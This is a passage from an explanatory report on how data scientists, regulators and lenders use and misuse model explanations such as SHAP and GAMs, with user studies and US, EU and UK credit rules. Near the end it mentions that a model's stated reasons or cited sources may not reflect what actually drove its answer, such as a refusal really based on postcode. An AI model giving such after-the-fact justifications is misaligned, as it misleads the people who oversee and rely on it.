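The bank's data scientists were much less willing to deploy their model, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 7. Some said they would first ask business colleagues whether the explanations made sense. They also complained that the model's accuracy was too low, so their caution may not have come from the plots. One researcher watched every session and coded all the answers, and being watched may have made participants more careful.

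### Whether ready-made plots help

Neither study included people without an explanation tool, so neither could show whether the tools helped. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the missing-values test with online crowd workers and added a group who saw only the model's predictions. Workers with SHAP or GAM explanations found the fault more reliably than those with LIME or predictions alone. So the plots contain useful evidence, at least for this fault. But a data scientist without a plot can write code to look for the fault, which the crowd workers couldn't do.

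In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested that alternative with 119 practitioners, 35 of them data scientists by job title. Everyone got a notebook with the income data, including the spike at 38 and the duplicated education column, and answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove and which change would reverse a prediction. Two groups had ready-made plots, and two had interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google. The control group had an ordinary notebook with an XGBoost model.

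| | Ordinary notebook | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Microsoft dashboard (GAM) | Google dashboard (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes spent | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The people with an ordinary notebook got the most answers right but took about four to six times as long as the other groups. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The four groups with explanation tools scored barely above that. They probably weren't guessing, because some of the wrong options were tempting, such as an answer based on the most eye-catching part of a chart or on a common belief about who earns more.

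Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to satisficing, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. A finished chart provides such an answer within seconds. Someone who has to write the code looks at the data along the way, and the control group read more documentation and wrote more code than the others.

The control group also had some explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features and raw partial dependence values, along with a link to a tool for explaining single predictions. One of the hints contained the explanation chart that the other groups saw from the start. The experiment therefore compares charts that appear automatically with evidence that people have to look for. This makes it fairly strong evidence against giving data scientists a finished dashboard, but weak evidence against SHAP itself.

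The GAM's advantage also nearly disappeared. The difference between GAM and SHAP plots (44.2% against 42.4%) was not statistically significant. The 2020 survey had mostly tested whether people could read values off a plot, while these questions required them to reason about the model and the data, and a more readable plot may not be enough for that.

Confidence was an unreliable guide to accuracy. In the 2020 survey, people who felt they understood the plots read them more accurately. But in the later study, people who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident in their answers and more likely to suspect errors in the data. This may be partly because the control group was both the most accurate and the most cautious, so the later result doesn't show that doubt makes an individual more accurate.

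### Whether experience helps

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots better and gave lower ratings for deployment. In the 2024 experiment, more experienced people were just as likely to settle for a plausible answer, and only slightly less likely to pick the wrong answer that a chart made most obvious.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP on data about the passengers of the Titanic. Sessions lasted a little over an hour, and participants spent about a third of that time on the SHAP plots. On ten questions afterwards, the novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The groups were small and the scores varied a lot, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

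The two groups made different kinds of mistakes. Novices read every plot closely and rechecked it before answering, but assumed SHAP showed the truth about the data. Experts formed a hypothesis first and used SHAP to test it, then often stopped looking once they felt they understood enough. Several experts also blamed SHAP for patterns that came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that SHAP had helped by revealing these problems.

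"Expert" is a generous label here because all the participants were between 21 and 30, and Naqvi and colleagues assigned most of them by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. In a first round of recruiting, 400 people scored high on the test, but most of those interviewed knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through universities, professional groups and people they trusted. Anyone who now surveys data scientists online faces the same problem.

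Harmanpreet Kaur co-wrote three of the practitioner studies, and Baghele's thesis follows the design of her 2020 study. Much of this evidence therefore comes from one line of research that uses similar tasks and small public datasets.

### Spotting a faulty model

A data scientist may also use explanations to decide whether a whole model is fit for use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this with image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. In one test, they trained a model on pictures that placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the background. The attribution methods revealed this by highlighting the background.

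The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. Participants saw photos, the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three attribution methods. They rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
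|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on mislabelled images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained on mislabelled images, mainly because its predictions were wrong. The heat maps could hardly have helped, since they looked much the same whether an image's training label was right or wrong. People were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Most said the heat map had not highlighted the part they expected, yet some still recommended selling the model. When the heat maps were made with Integrated Gradients, this model got the same median rating as the sound one.

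This result is discouraging for the use of explanations as a safety check. A test score will usually expose a model that makes many wrong predictions. Explanations matter most for a model like the newsgroup classifier, which scores well for a bad reason, and people hesitated over this kind of fault. The participants had varying levels of expertise and were judging photos, so data scientists might do better with a table of loans. They might also do worse, because recognising a suspicious income curve takes more knowledge than seeing that a background isn't a dog. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) adds that people often don't know in advance which false clue to look for.

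Choosing a readable model doesn't remove the problem, because people can see all of a model's coefficients and still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people models that predicted house prices, and varied the number of features and whether people could see how the model worked. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, people found it easier to work out what a model with few features would predict, but neither change affected how willing they were to follow its predictions. Too much transparency could lead them to follow the model when it was wrong, because they had more information than they could handle. The participants were end users rather than data scientists, and they judged single predictions instead of checking a model before launch.

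### Remedies that researchers have tested

Adding interactive features, which let people ask follow-up questions, raised mental effort in the 2024 experiment and did not improve the answers. Participants complained about the number of colours, words and controls. Kaur and colleagues had expected the dashboards to make people think harder, so this result went against their hypothesis.

The evidence on tutorials is less direct. Everyone in the 2020 survey had access to a standard tutorial, yet very few could describe the axes, so providing one isn't enough. The survey had no group without a tutorial, so it can't show how much the tutorial helped. In the Titanic study, novices misread the more complicated plots at first but became more accurate during the session. This improvement could have come from practice or from thinking aloud, which they did throughout.

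Choosing better examples has had more success. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested how well people could predict a model's behaviour after seeing LIME or SHAP explanations. They did significantly better when the examples included counterfactual cases and cases the model had got wrong, especially with LIME. People also found SHAP explanations harder to understand for cases close to the model's decision boundary. For a lender, those are the applicants who only just passed or failed, and probably the ones whose explanations people most want to see. A data scientist could add a few such cases to a report with almost no extra work.

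### AI assistants that interpret the plots

Data scientists can now ask a language model what a SHAP plot means. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation plots from seven scenarios, with and without accompanying text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in the system by 0.26. People with the least experience of these plots gained the most, so data scientists would probably gain less.

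Those ratings don't show whether anyone read the plots correctly. The data scientists in the 2020 study also felt they understood their plots, but they missed three quarters of the faults in the data. More trust isn't necessarily an improvement either. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware? (2025)* compared six common plots of biased models and found that better comprehension went with lower trust, as it should when the model is unfair.

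Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but with language models as the readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 summarized the SHAP values for a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, then acted as readers in five tasks. The summaries did not improve accuracy in any task. In the first, the readers estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a summary.

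The summaries also made the readers less likely to flag forecasts based on unusual inputs, where the model was unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues think that a fluent account of an odd case makes it seem normal. They also report that adding a summary raised the readers' confidence, whatever the text said. The evidence for that is mixed, because in the first task the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. A data scientist might not respond as these two models did, but the people who explained away the spike at age 38 accepted a fault without a written summary to persuade them.

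## Explanations in lending, medicine and other deployed systems

Someone else could correct a data scientist who misreads a plot, but only if the explanation reaches someone else. Bhatt and colleagues found that it often stopped with the engineers. Most of the organisations in their interviews about deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in the field. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had consulted for companies. The paper lists eight of the systems they described:

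| Field | What the model judges | Explanation | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
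| Content moderation | Sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Engineers in quality assurance |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers in quality assurance |

The explanations were for engineers in five of the eight cases and for staff who act on the model's output in the other three. None were for borrowers, patients or people who post content. The eight cases are a selection, so the proportions mean little, but the interviews as a whole showed the same pattern. Shapley values were the most common type of attribution, and nobody reported deploying a global explanation.

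The explanations did help the engineers. At one company that analysed video of drivers' faces, heat maps showed that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The company also combined the two approaches to explainability, using black-box networks to detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then fitting a simple model to those signs to judge whether the driver was drowsy.

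### Why explanations stayed inside the organisation

Several organisations wanted to show explanations to the people affected but failed. One insurer hoped to tell drivers how it priced people like them by finding the past drivers who had most influenced each prediction. The calculation was too slow. When the insurer ran it anyway, it kept returning the same few unusual drivers, because they influenced everyone's prediction even though they were unlike the other drivers.

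At banks supplied by one credit model company, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch. Loan officers could see the values afterwards, and customer support could tell people what had gone into a decision. The message would give a percentage, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The company still only hoped to show explanations to applicants directly.

That percentage is the size of one SHAP value divided by the total size of all of them, which is a strange number to give a customer. In the loan example, low income added 12.5 points of risk and the missed payment added 17.5, so the missed payment would be "58% of the decision". Suppose the model also used time in the job, and this applicant's long spell with one employer lowered the risk by 10 points. The missed payment would still add 17.5 points, but its share would fall to 44%.

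Organisations mostly judged explanations by whether experts agreed with them. The credit supplier preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's results did not match human intuition. Judging explanations this way is understandable in a product, but it favours those that look right, whether or not they are accurate.

Bhatt and colleagues also heard concerns about privacy, since explanations can reveal information about the model or its training data. They heard too that executives wanted "explainability" as a formality. Many organisations still used older methods such as logistic regression, probably because they needed simpler models.

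Later interviews by Habiba and colleagues and a later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that explanations had a somewhat wider audience, including legal specialists and experts in other fields, but the samples differ too much to establish a trend. Lending in the United States is the clearest exception, because lenders must by law give reasons to the people they refuse.

### From a credit score to a refusal letter

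The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses a credit application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. According to a 1976 Senate report, the requirement was meant to show applicants where their credit was deficient and to let them correct the mistake if the lender had acted on wrong information.

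The industry calls these reasons reason codes. Lenders had to produce them long before SHAP existed, and the official method was designed for scorecards. Suppose a lender requires 50 points and an applicant gets 25:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| Income | 10 | 22 | 21 |
| Time in job | 5 | 12 | 12 |
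| Total | 25 | 64 | 52 |

The official interpretation of Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants who passed by a small margin. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20, 12 and 7 points, so payment history is the first reason. Compared with those who barely passed, the gaps are 9, 11 and 7 points, so income is the first reason. The interpretation also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

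This is the same choice as picking background data for SHAP, described earlier, but it appears in a rule written for much simpler models. Two lenders could use the same scorecard, refuse the same person, and lawfully list different reasons first in the letter. Refused applicants want to know what separated them from someone who got the loan, and comparing them with people who barely passed seems closer to answering that.

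#### The same letter from a boosting model

A boosting model has no printed points to compare, so the data scientist can use SHAP values instead. In a typical pipeline, the model might give an applicant a 55% risk, above the lender's cut-off of 20%. The software then calculates each feature's contribution against a chosen background, discards the features that helped the applicant, and ranks the rest. A lookup table turns the top few into sentences.

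An explanation can lose fidelity at every step, even if the SHAP values are exact. Many credit models have several columns on nearly the same subject. Suppose three columns about late payments contribute 4 points each and low income contributes 9. Income ranks first if the software treats the columns separately, but late payments rank first, with 12 points, if it adds the late-payment columns together. Neither ranking is wrong, so the data scientist has to decide which columns make up one reason.

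The lookup table loses more information because some features fit none of the usual phrases. Regulation B's sample forms include reasons such as "length of employment", but one of Evite and colleagues' interviewees used the number of times a customer logs in to the bank's app. A vague substitute about the customer's banking relationship would hide the real reason. Under the official interpretation, which gives the age of a car as an example, lenders must disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

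A list of separate reasons also omits the interactions between them. A letter that lists "income" and "payment history" doesn't show that low income adds far more risk for someone who has also missed a payment.

A true reason may also be poor advice. Low income was a principal reason for this refusal, but a higher income alone would not have brought the risk below the lender's cut-off. The letter serves the Senate's second purpose better than its first, since an applicant who never missed a payment can immediately spot the mistake if the letter cites missed payments.

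A readable model such as a scorecard solves only part of this problem. It makes each factor's contribution exact and free of interactions, but someone still has to choose the comparison group, combine related factors and write the explanation. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies to the attribution step, but the later steps can mislead applicants whichever model the lender uses.

### What US rules require in December 2026

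Under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. It isn't enough to say that they failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, but in its interpretation of the rule, it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The bureau used to have a more specific position on complex models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, but warned that these are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. For data scientists, this was the closest thing to an official requirement that explanations be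 faithful to the model.

The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* records. It withdrew 66 other documents at the same time, and according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, but they no longer have the bureau's account of how it applies to models that people cannot interpret.

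The bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Lenders therefore have one less legal reason to check whether a feature is a proxy for race or sex.

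#### Guidance on model risk

Banks are also accountable to supervisors for their models. Some of the data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed were preparing models for audits under SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also rescinded a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

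The new guidance mentions interpretability once. It says a bank may judge whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it, but that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank can therefore use a black-box model and support it with, for example, a SHAP analysis, though the agencies don't require one. The agencies treat complexity as a source of risk and expect closer testing of complex models that matter to the business. In practice this gives simple models an advantage, because a bank has less to test and document.

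The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely. The guidance does not cover generative AI, but the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

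US banks must explain individual credit refusals, and they are loosely expected to understand their models. A data scientist who treats these as one task may produce a global ranking of the model's features that satisfies the auditors but is useless for the letters telling applicants why they were refused.

### Europe's rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this right means in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment.

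The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

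The Court suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation, which a SHAP value does not supply. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that predicts the same refusals for different reasons, though the Court did not discuss particular explanation tools.

The second law is the AI Act, which classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 13, suppliers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Neither article requires a readable model or names an explanation method.

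The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for credit scoring and similar uses. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delay the high-risk duties to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it relies on the same definition of high-risk, so in practice it probably won't apply until they do. The GDPR right already applies, so the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is more pressing for lenders.

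### The UK regulator's examples

The UK has no equivalent rule aimed at AI in lending. *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research paper (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons et al., 2025), notes that the regulator's framework "does not speak directly to explainability of AI systems". The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to meet customers' information needs and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications work. A firm whose explanations are faithful to the model could still fail that duty if customers misread them.

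Firms had asked for something more concrete. In June 2026, the trade publication FOW (2026) reported that the FCA was discussing practical problems with them, including how they explain AI-driven decisions. The result was the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement.

The examples concentrate on three subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Explainability is not one of the three, but it is relevant to the first two. Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look harder at firms' use of AI and advises firms to compare each of their systems with the examples. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’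 on AI providers* (2026) reports that the regulator also warned firms about relying too much on AI suppliers.

*BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) says that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. This is one lawyer's opinion, but examples do have an obvious weakness compared with rules, because a data scientist can copy a good example without knowing whether a different approach would have been acceptable.

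### What the pneumonia model had learned

In medicine, the best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home and the others admitted. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of about 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another team on the project had trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

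The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns like this the network had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Using records of 14,199 patients with 46 features, they fitted an additive model with pairwise interaction terms, a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. Its terms again showed the asthma effect, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, presumably because they too received faster or more intensive care. Doctors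 could examine each term and delete or redraw any that would be dangerous to act on.

The second group of findings makes the case persuasive. Anyone who had heard the asthma story could have tested a black box for asthma, but fewer people would have thought to test for chest pain, and the curves showed its effect without a specific test. Still, someone with medical knowledge had to look at the curve and object, because a readable plot had not stopped the data scientists from accepting a spike at age 38.

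### Validation in place of explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that it is better to require proof that a medical AI system is accurate and reliable for a specific use than to require an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they used lithium with little idea of its mechanism. Doctors were justified in using both because they had evidence that the treatments helped. Medicine also has a long record of plausible theories that led doctors to harm their patients.

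Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize post-hoc explanations in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Suppose a heat map for a chest X-ray highlights part of one lung, where the doctor sees a shadow. The map shows only where the model found something, and the model might have responded to the shape of the heart's edge or to a fault in the image. The doctor has to infer the reason herself, and she will naturally assume that the model detected the shadow too. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals, as the better protection for patients.

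Ghassemi and colleagues do see a use for explanations in troubleshooting and auditing a model as a whole, which is roughly how Bhatt and colleagues found organisations using them. So Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explanations that justify one decision to one person, which organisations rarely managed to provide.

Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to pneumonia patients who have asthma, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without that care. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients. That prediction is accurate for held-out patients and at any other hospital that treats asthma the same way. It causes harm only if a hospital uses it to send asthma patients home, because 20% of them would then die.

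London's position is consistent with this, because he asks for evidence about a specific use, and predicting who will die under current care is a different use from deciding who needs care. A trial in which some hospitals followed the model would reveal the problem, but patients might die in the process. A doctor who reads the asthma term can object before any patient is involved. For a hospital, reading the model first and then running the trial is plainly better than doing either alone, and it sacrifices no accuracy if the readable model predicts as well as the black box, as it did here.

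The reply works less well for post-hoc explanations. A SHAP plot could have revealed the same asthma pattern, but a heat map doesn't show a doctor an error as clearly as a model term that has the wrong sign. For images, where there are few interpretable alternatives, the right test may be the kind of experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of post-hoc explanations. Such an experiment is a form of validation because it tests the doctor and the explanation together.

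### Tests with fraud analysts

Few experiments measure this with professionals doing their own work. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), by Jesus, Belém and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, reports one in which three fraud analysts reviewed real online transactions and decided which were fraudulent. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally both of these with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a simpler attribution method for tree-based models.

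The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate. Adding an explanation to the score recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Whether explanations helped therefore depends on whether the comparison is with the score alone or the data alone.

Three people is a very small sample, and they went through the stages in order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Accuracy is also an odd way to judge this work. An analyst who misses one fraud of $900 makes fewer mistakes than a colleague who misses three of $50, but costs the company six times as much.

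In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a more realistic design, including judging decisions by their value to the business. They found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added anything to the data and the score. Some of the researchers had worked on the first study and had little to gain from undermining it, which makes the reversal more convincing.

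The improvement in the first study did not reappear when the experiment more closely matched the job. A study of this size could miss a small effect, so the result does not prove that explanations are useless to fraud analysts. But a company that had chosen an explanation tool based on the first study would have had no good reason for its choice.

### A test with 8,860 consumers

For the FCA experiment, Belton and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five decisions on imaginary credit applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant and either accepted or challenged each decision. They knew the algorithm behind the decisions could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

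Two of the decisions were right and three were wrong. In one wrong decision, the lender had recorded a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed that there was none. In another, the algorithm had refused someone earning £180,000 a year solely because of a debt collection account. In the third, it had not taken into account relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from, and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. The second listed the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction, like a simplified attribution chart. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

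| Share who judged correctly | Data | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Relied on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored relevant features | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

The last three columns add rounded differences to rounded figures, so they may be off by a point, though the pattern is clear. Information about how the algorithm worked hardly affected people's judgment of correct decisions, and some of it helped slightly when the data was wrong. But the information made people considerably worse at noticing the algorithm's bad reasoning, and they did worst when shown the exact rule.

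The algorithm was a decision tree, so the rule was completely faithful to the model. That didn't help, because people's problem wasn't a lack of fidelity. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule encourages people to check whether the lender followed it, when they should be asking whether the rule makes sense. Similarly, a participant in Kaur and colleagues' study confirmed that the data agreed with SHAP and stopped there. Belton and colleagues also suggest that errors are harder to spot among more information.

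A simpler reason may also be that the data explanation included facts the algorithm had not used. It compared them with those of past applicants, so a very high income would stand out. The other explanations listed only what the algorithm considered, so someone looking for a fact it had ignored would not find it there. If so, the experiment shows more about the effect of leaving out unused facts than about the amount of explanation. Every SHAP-based reason code leaves out such facts too.

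With the fuller explanations, the share of people who could identify the most important feature rose from 67% to about 85%. People given these explanations were also more likely to feel able to challenge a wrong decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72%), although they were worse at recognising one. A lender that surveyed its customers would conclude that the fuller explanations were an improvement.

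The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether explaining a decision is better than not explaining it. Wrong decisions were also far more common than they should be at a real lender, and participants lost nothing by challenging one. The researchers stress that their simplified algorithm does not represent how lenders decide, and that they are not setting expectations for firms. Participants had to find the false debt collection account by comparing two lists, whereas real applicants who had never had such an account would recognize the error as soon as they saw it in the letter.

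## Language models and systems bought from vendors

When a lender buys a model instead of training one, the vendor has already chosen between a scorecard and a boosting model. The lender's data scientist has to work out what the model does, sometimes only by sending it inputs and reading the outputs.

### Explaining a model from the outside

A lender that buys its credit model from a vendor may only be able to submit applications and get predicted risks back. It can still use permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactual searches, because these need only predictions from the model. It can't use the fast SHAP method for trees, which needs access to the trees themselves.

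A vendor may charge for each prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues suggested 20,000 predictions for ten features, which would cost $200 for one applicant at one cent each. Some systems also return only "approve" or "refuse". If such a system refuses applicants whose risk is above 20%, a feature that raises an applicant's risk from 5% to 19% appears to have no effect. If the vendor updates the model without notice, last month's charts describe a model that is no longer in use.

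### Attributions over words

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, take text as input, so an attribution method treats each word, or part of a word, as a feature. This creates a different problem, because words depend on each other far more than income and missed payments do.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from an applicant's letter, which includes the sentence "I have never missed a payment". A data scientist hides one or both of the important words and records the predictions:

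| Words left in the sentence | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "missed" | 25% |
| "never" only | 25% |
| "missed" only | 60% |
| Both | 5% |

SHAP divides the 20-point fall from 25% to 5% between "missed" and "never". "Missed" adds 35 points when it is counted first and subtracts 20 when it is counted second, so its average is +7.5. The same calculation gives "never" −27.5. The arithmetic is correct, but a loan officer would see "missed" highlighted as a reason for concern in a sentence that should reassure her.

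A 200-word letter has 200 features, one for each word, and every altered copy of the letter requires another run of a large network. If the model writes text instead of giving a risk, there is no single number to explain, because each word of a 300-word reply is a separate prediction that depends on all the words before it.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* concludes that SHAP and LIME need too much computing power and memory to be applied directly to large language models. It also points out that many tasks don't need a large model. One interviewee, who oversees models at a large financial firm in Canada, had used decision trees to classify text. So a bank could still use a readable model to sort complaints by subject, but not to write the replies.

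### What practitioners working with text report

*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical. They struggled to turn a vague worry about a model into a question they could answer with a tool, they depended on colleagues to investigate it, and different parts of the company had no standard way of working together. Some of this similarity may reflect their shared employer more than the work.

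The researchers then showed early designs for support tools to seven practitioners. They concluded that even people who call themselves experts are "perpetual intermediates", who need regular help with interpretability methods while they work, so one training course at the start of a job would probably not be enough.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, researchers contacted 94 people and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. Nine or ten of the 15 worked in industry (the paper gives both figures). Eight had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. The paper also reports that all 15 had used SHAP or LIME, which is possible only if nobody had used both.

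Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals, while most of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed said their method had helped. The samples and the questions both differ, and a method can help without being sufficient.

The interviewees mainly wanted explanations that were faithful and easy to understand, but they often had trouble judging whether an explanation was good. They had no agreed metrics or benchmarks, and few datasets in which people had marked the words that should matter. Some explanations took too long to compute for a live system, and some of the software was poorly maintained. Good explanations were harder to get for languages other than English. Interviewees also had trouble when they didn't know the subject, such as when a language engineer had to interpret explanations of decisions about medical texts.

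Most of the projects involved classification, where the model picks one of a few labels. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the text models of 2024 than about the chatbots and agents that many firms use now.

### The substitutes

Teams that cannot use an attribution have several other sources of evidence:

| Substitute | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its reasons | A justification in plain language | Whether those reasons produced the answer |
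| Reading its visible reasoning | Text that the model wrote before answering | Whether the answer depended on that text |
| Showing retrieved sources | Documents against which a person can check the answer | Whether the model used them |
| Logging each step | What the system received, looked up and did | Why it took each step |
| Testing on prepared cases | How the output changes with the input | Cases that nobody prepared |
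| Analysing internal activations | Which patterns were active inside the model | What those patterns mean, and whether they mattered |

Only the last of these requires access to the model's internal numbers. The best indication of what banks do is a forum post. The user, called ashater and apparently the Barclays analyst Ariye Shater, wrote that the industry mostly uses closed models from vendors, which are very hard to validate or interpret, and that validation is still based largely on how the models behave.

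### Records and reasons

Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads a loan application, retrieves the lending policy, opens a bank statement and drafts a refusal. An auditor can use a log of these steps to check whether the assistant retrieved the current policy and whether it opened the credit file. The log is worth keeping because many faults can be found this way, but it doesn't show that anything in the bank statement caused the refusal.

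A displayed source has the same limit. If the draft cites section 4 of the policy, the loan officer can check whether section 4 supports the refusal. But the model might have refused because of the applicant's postcode and cited the section afterwards.

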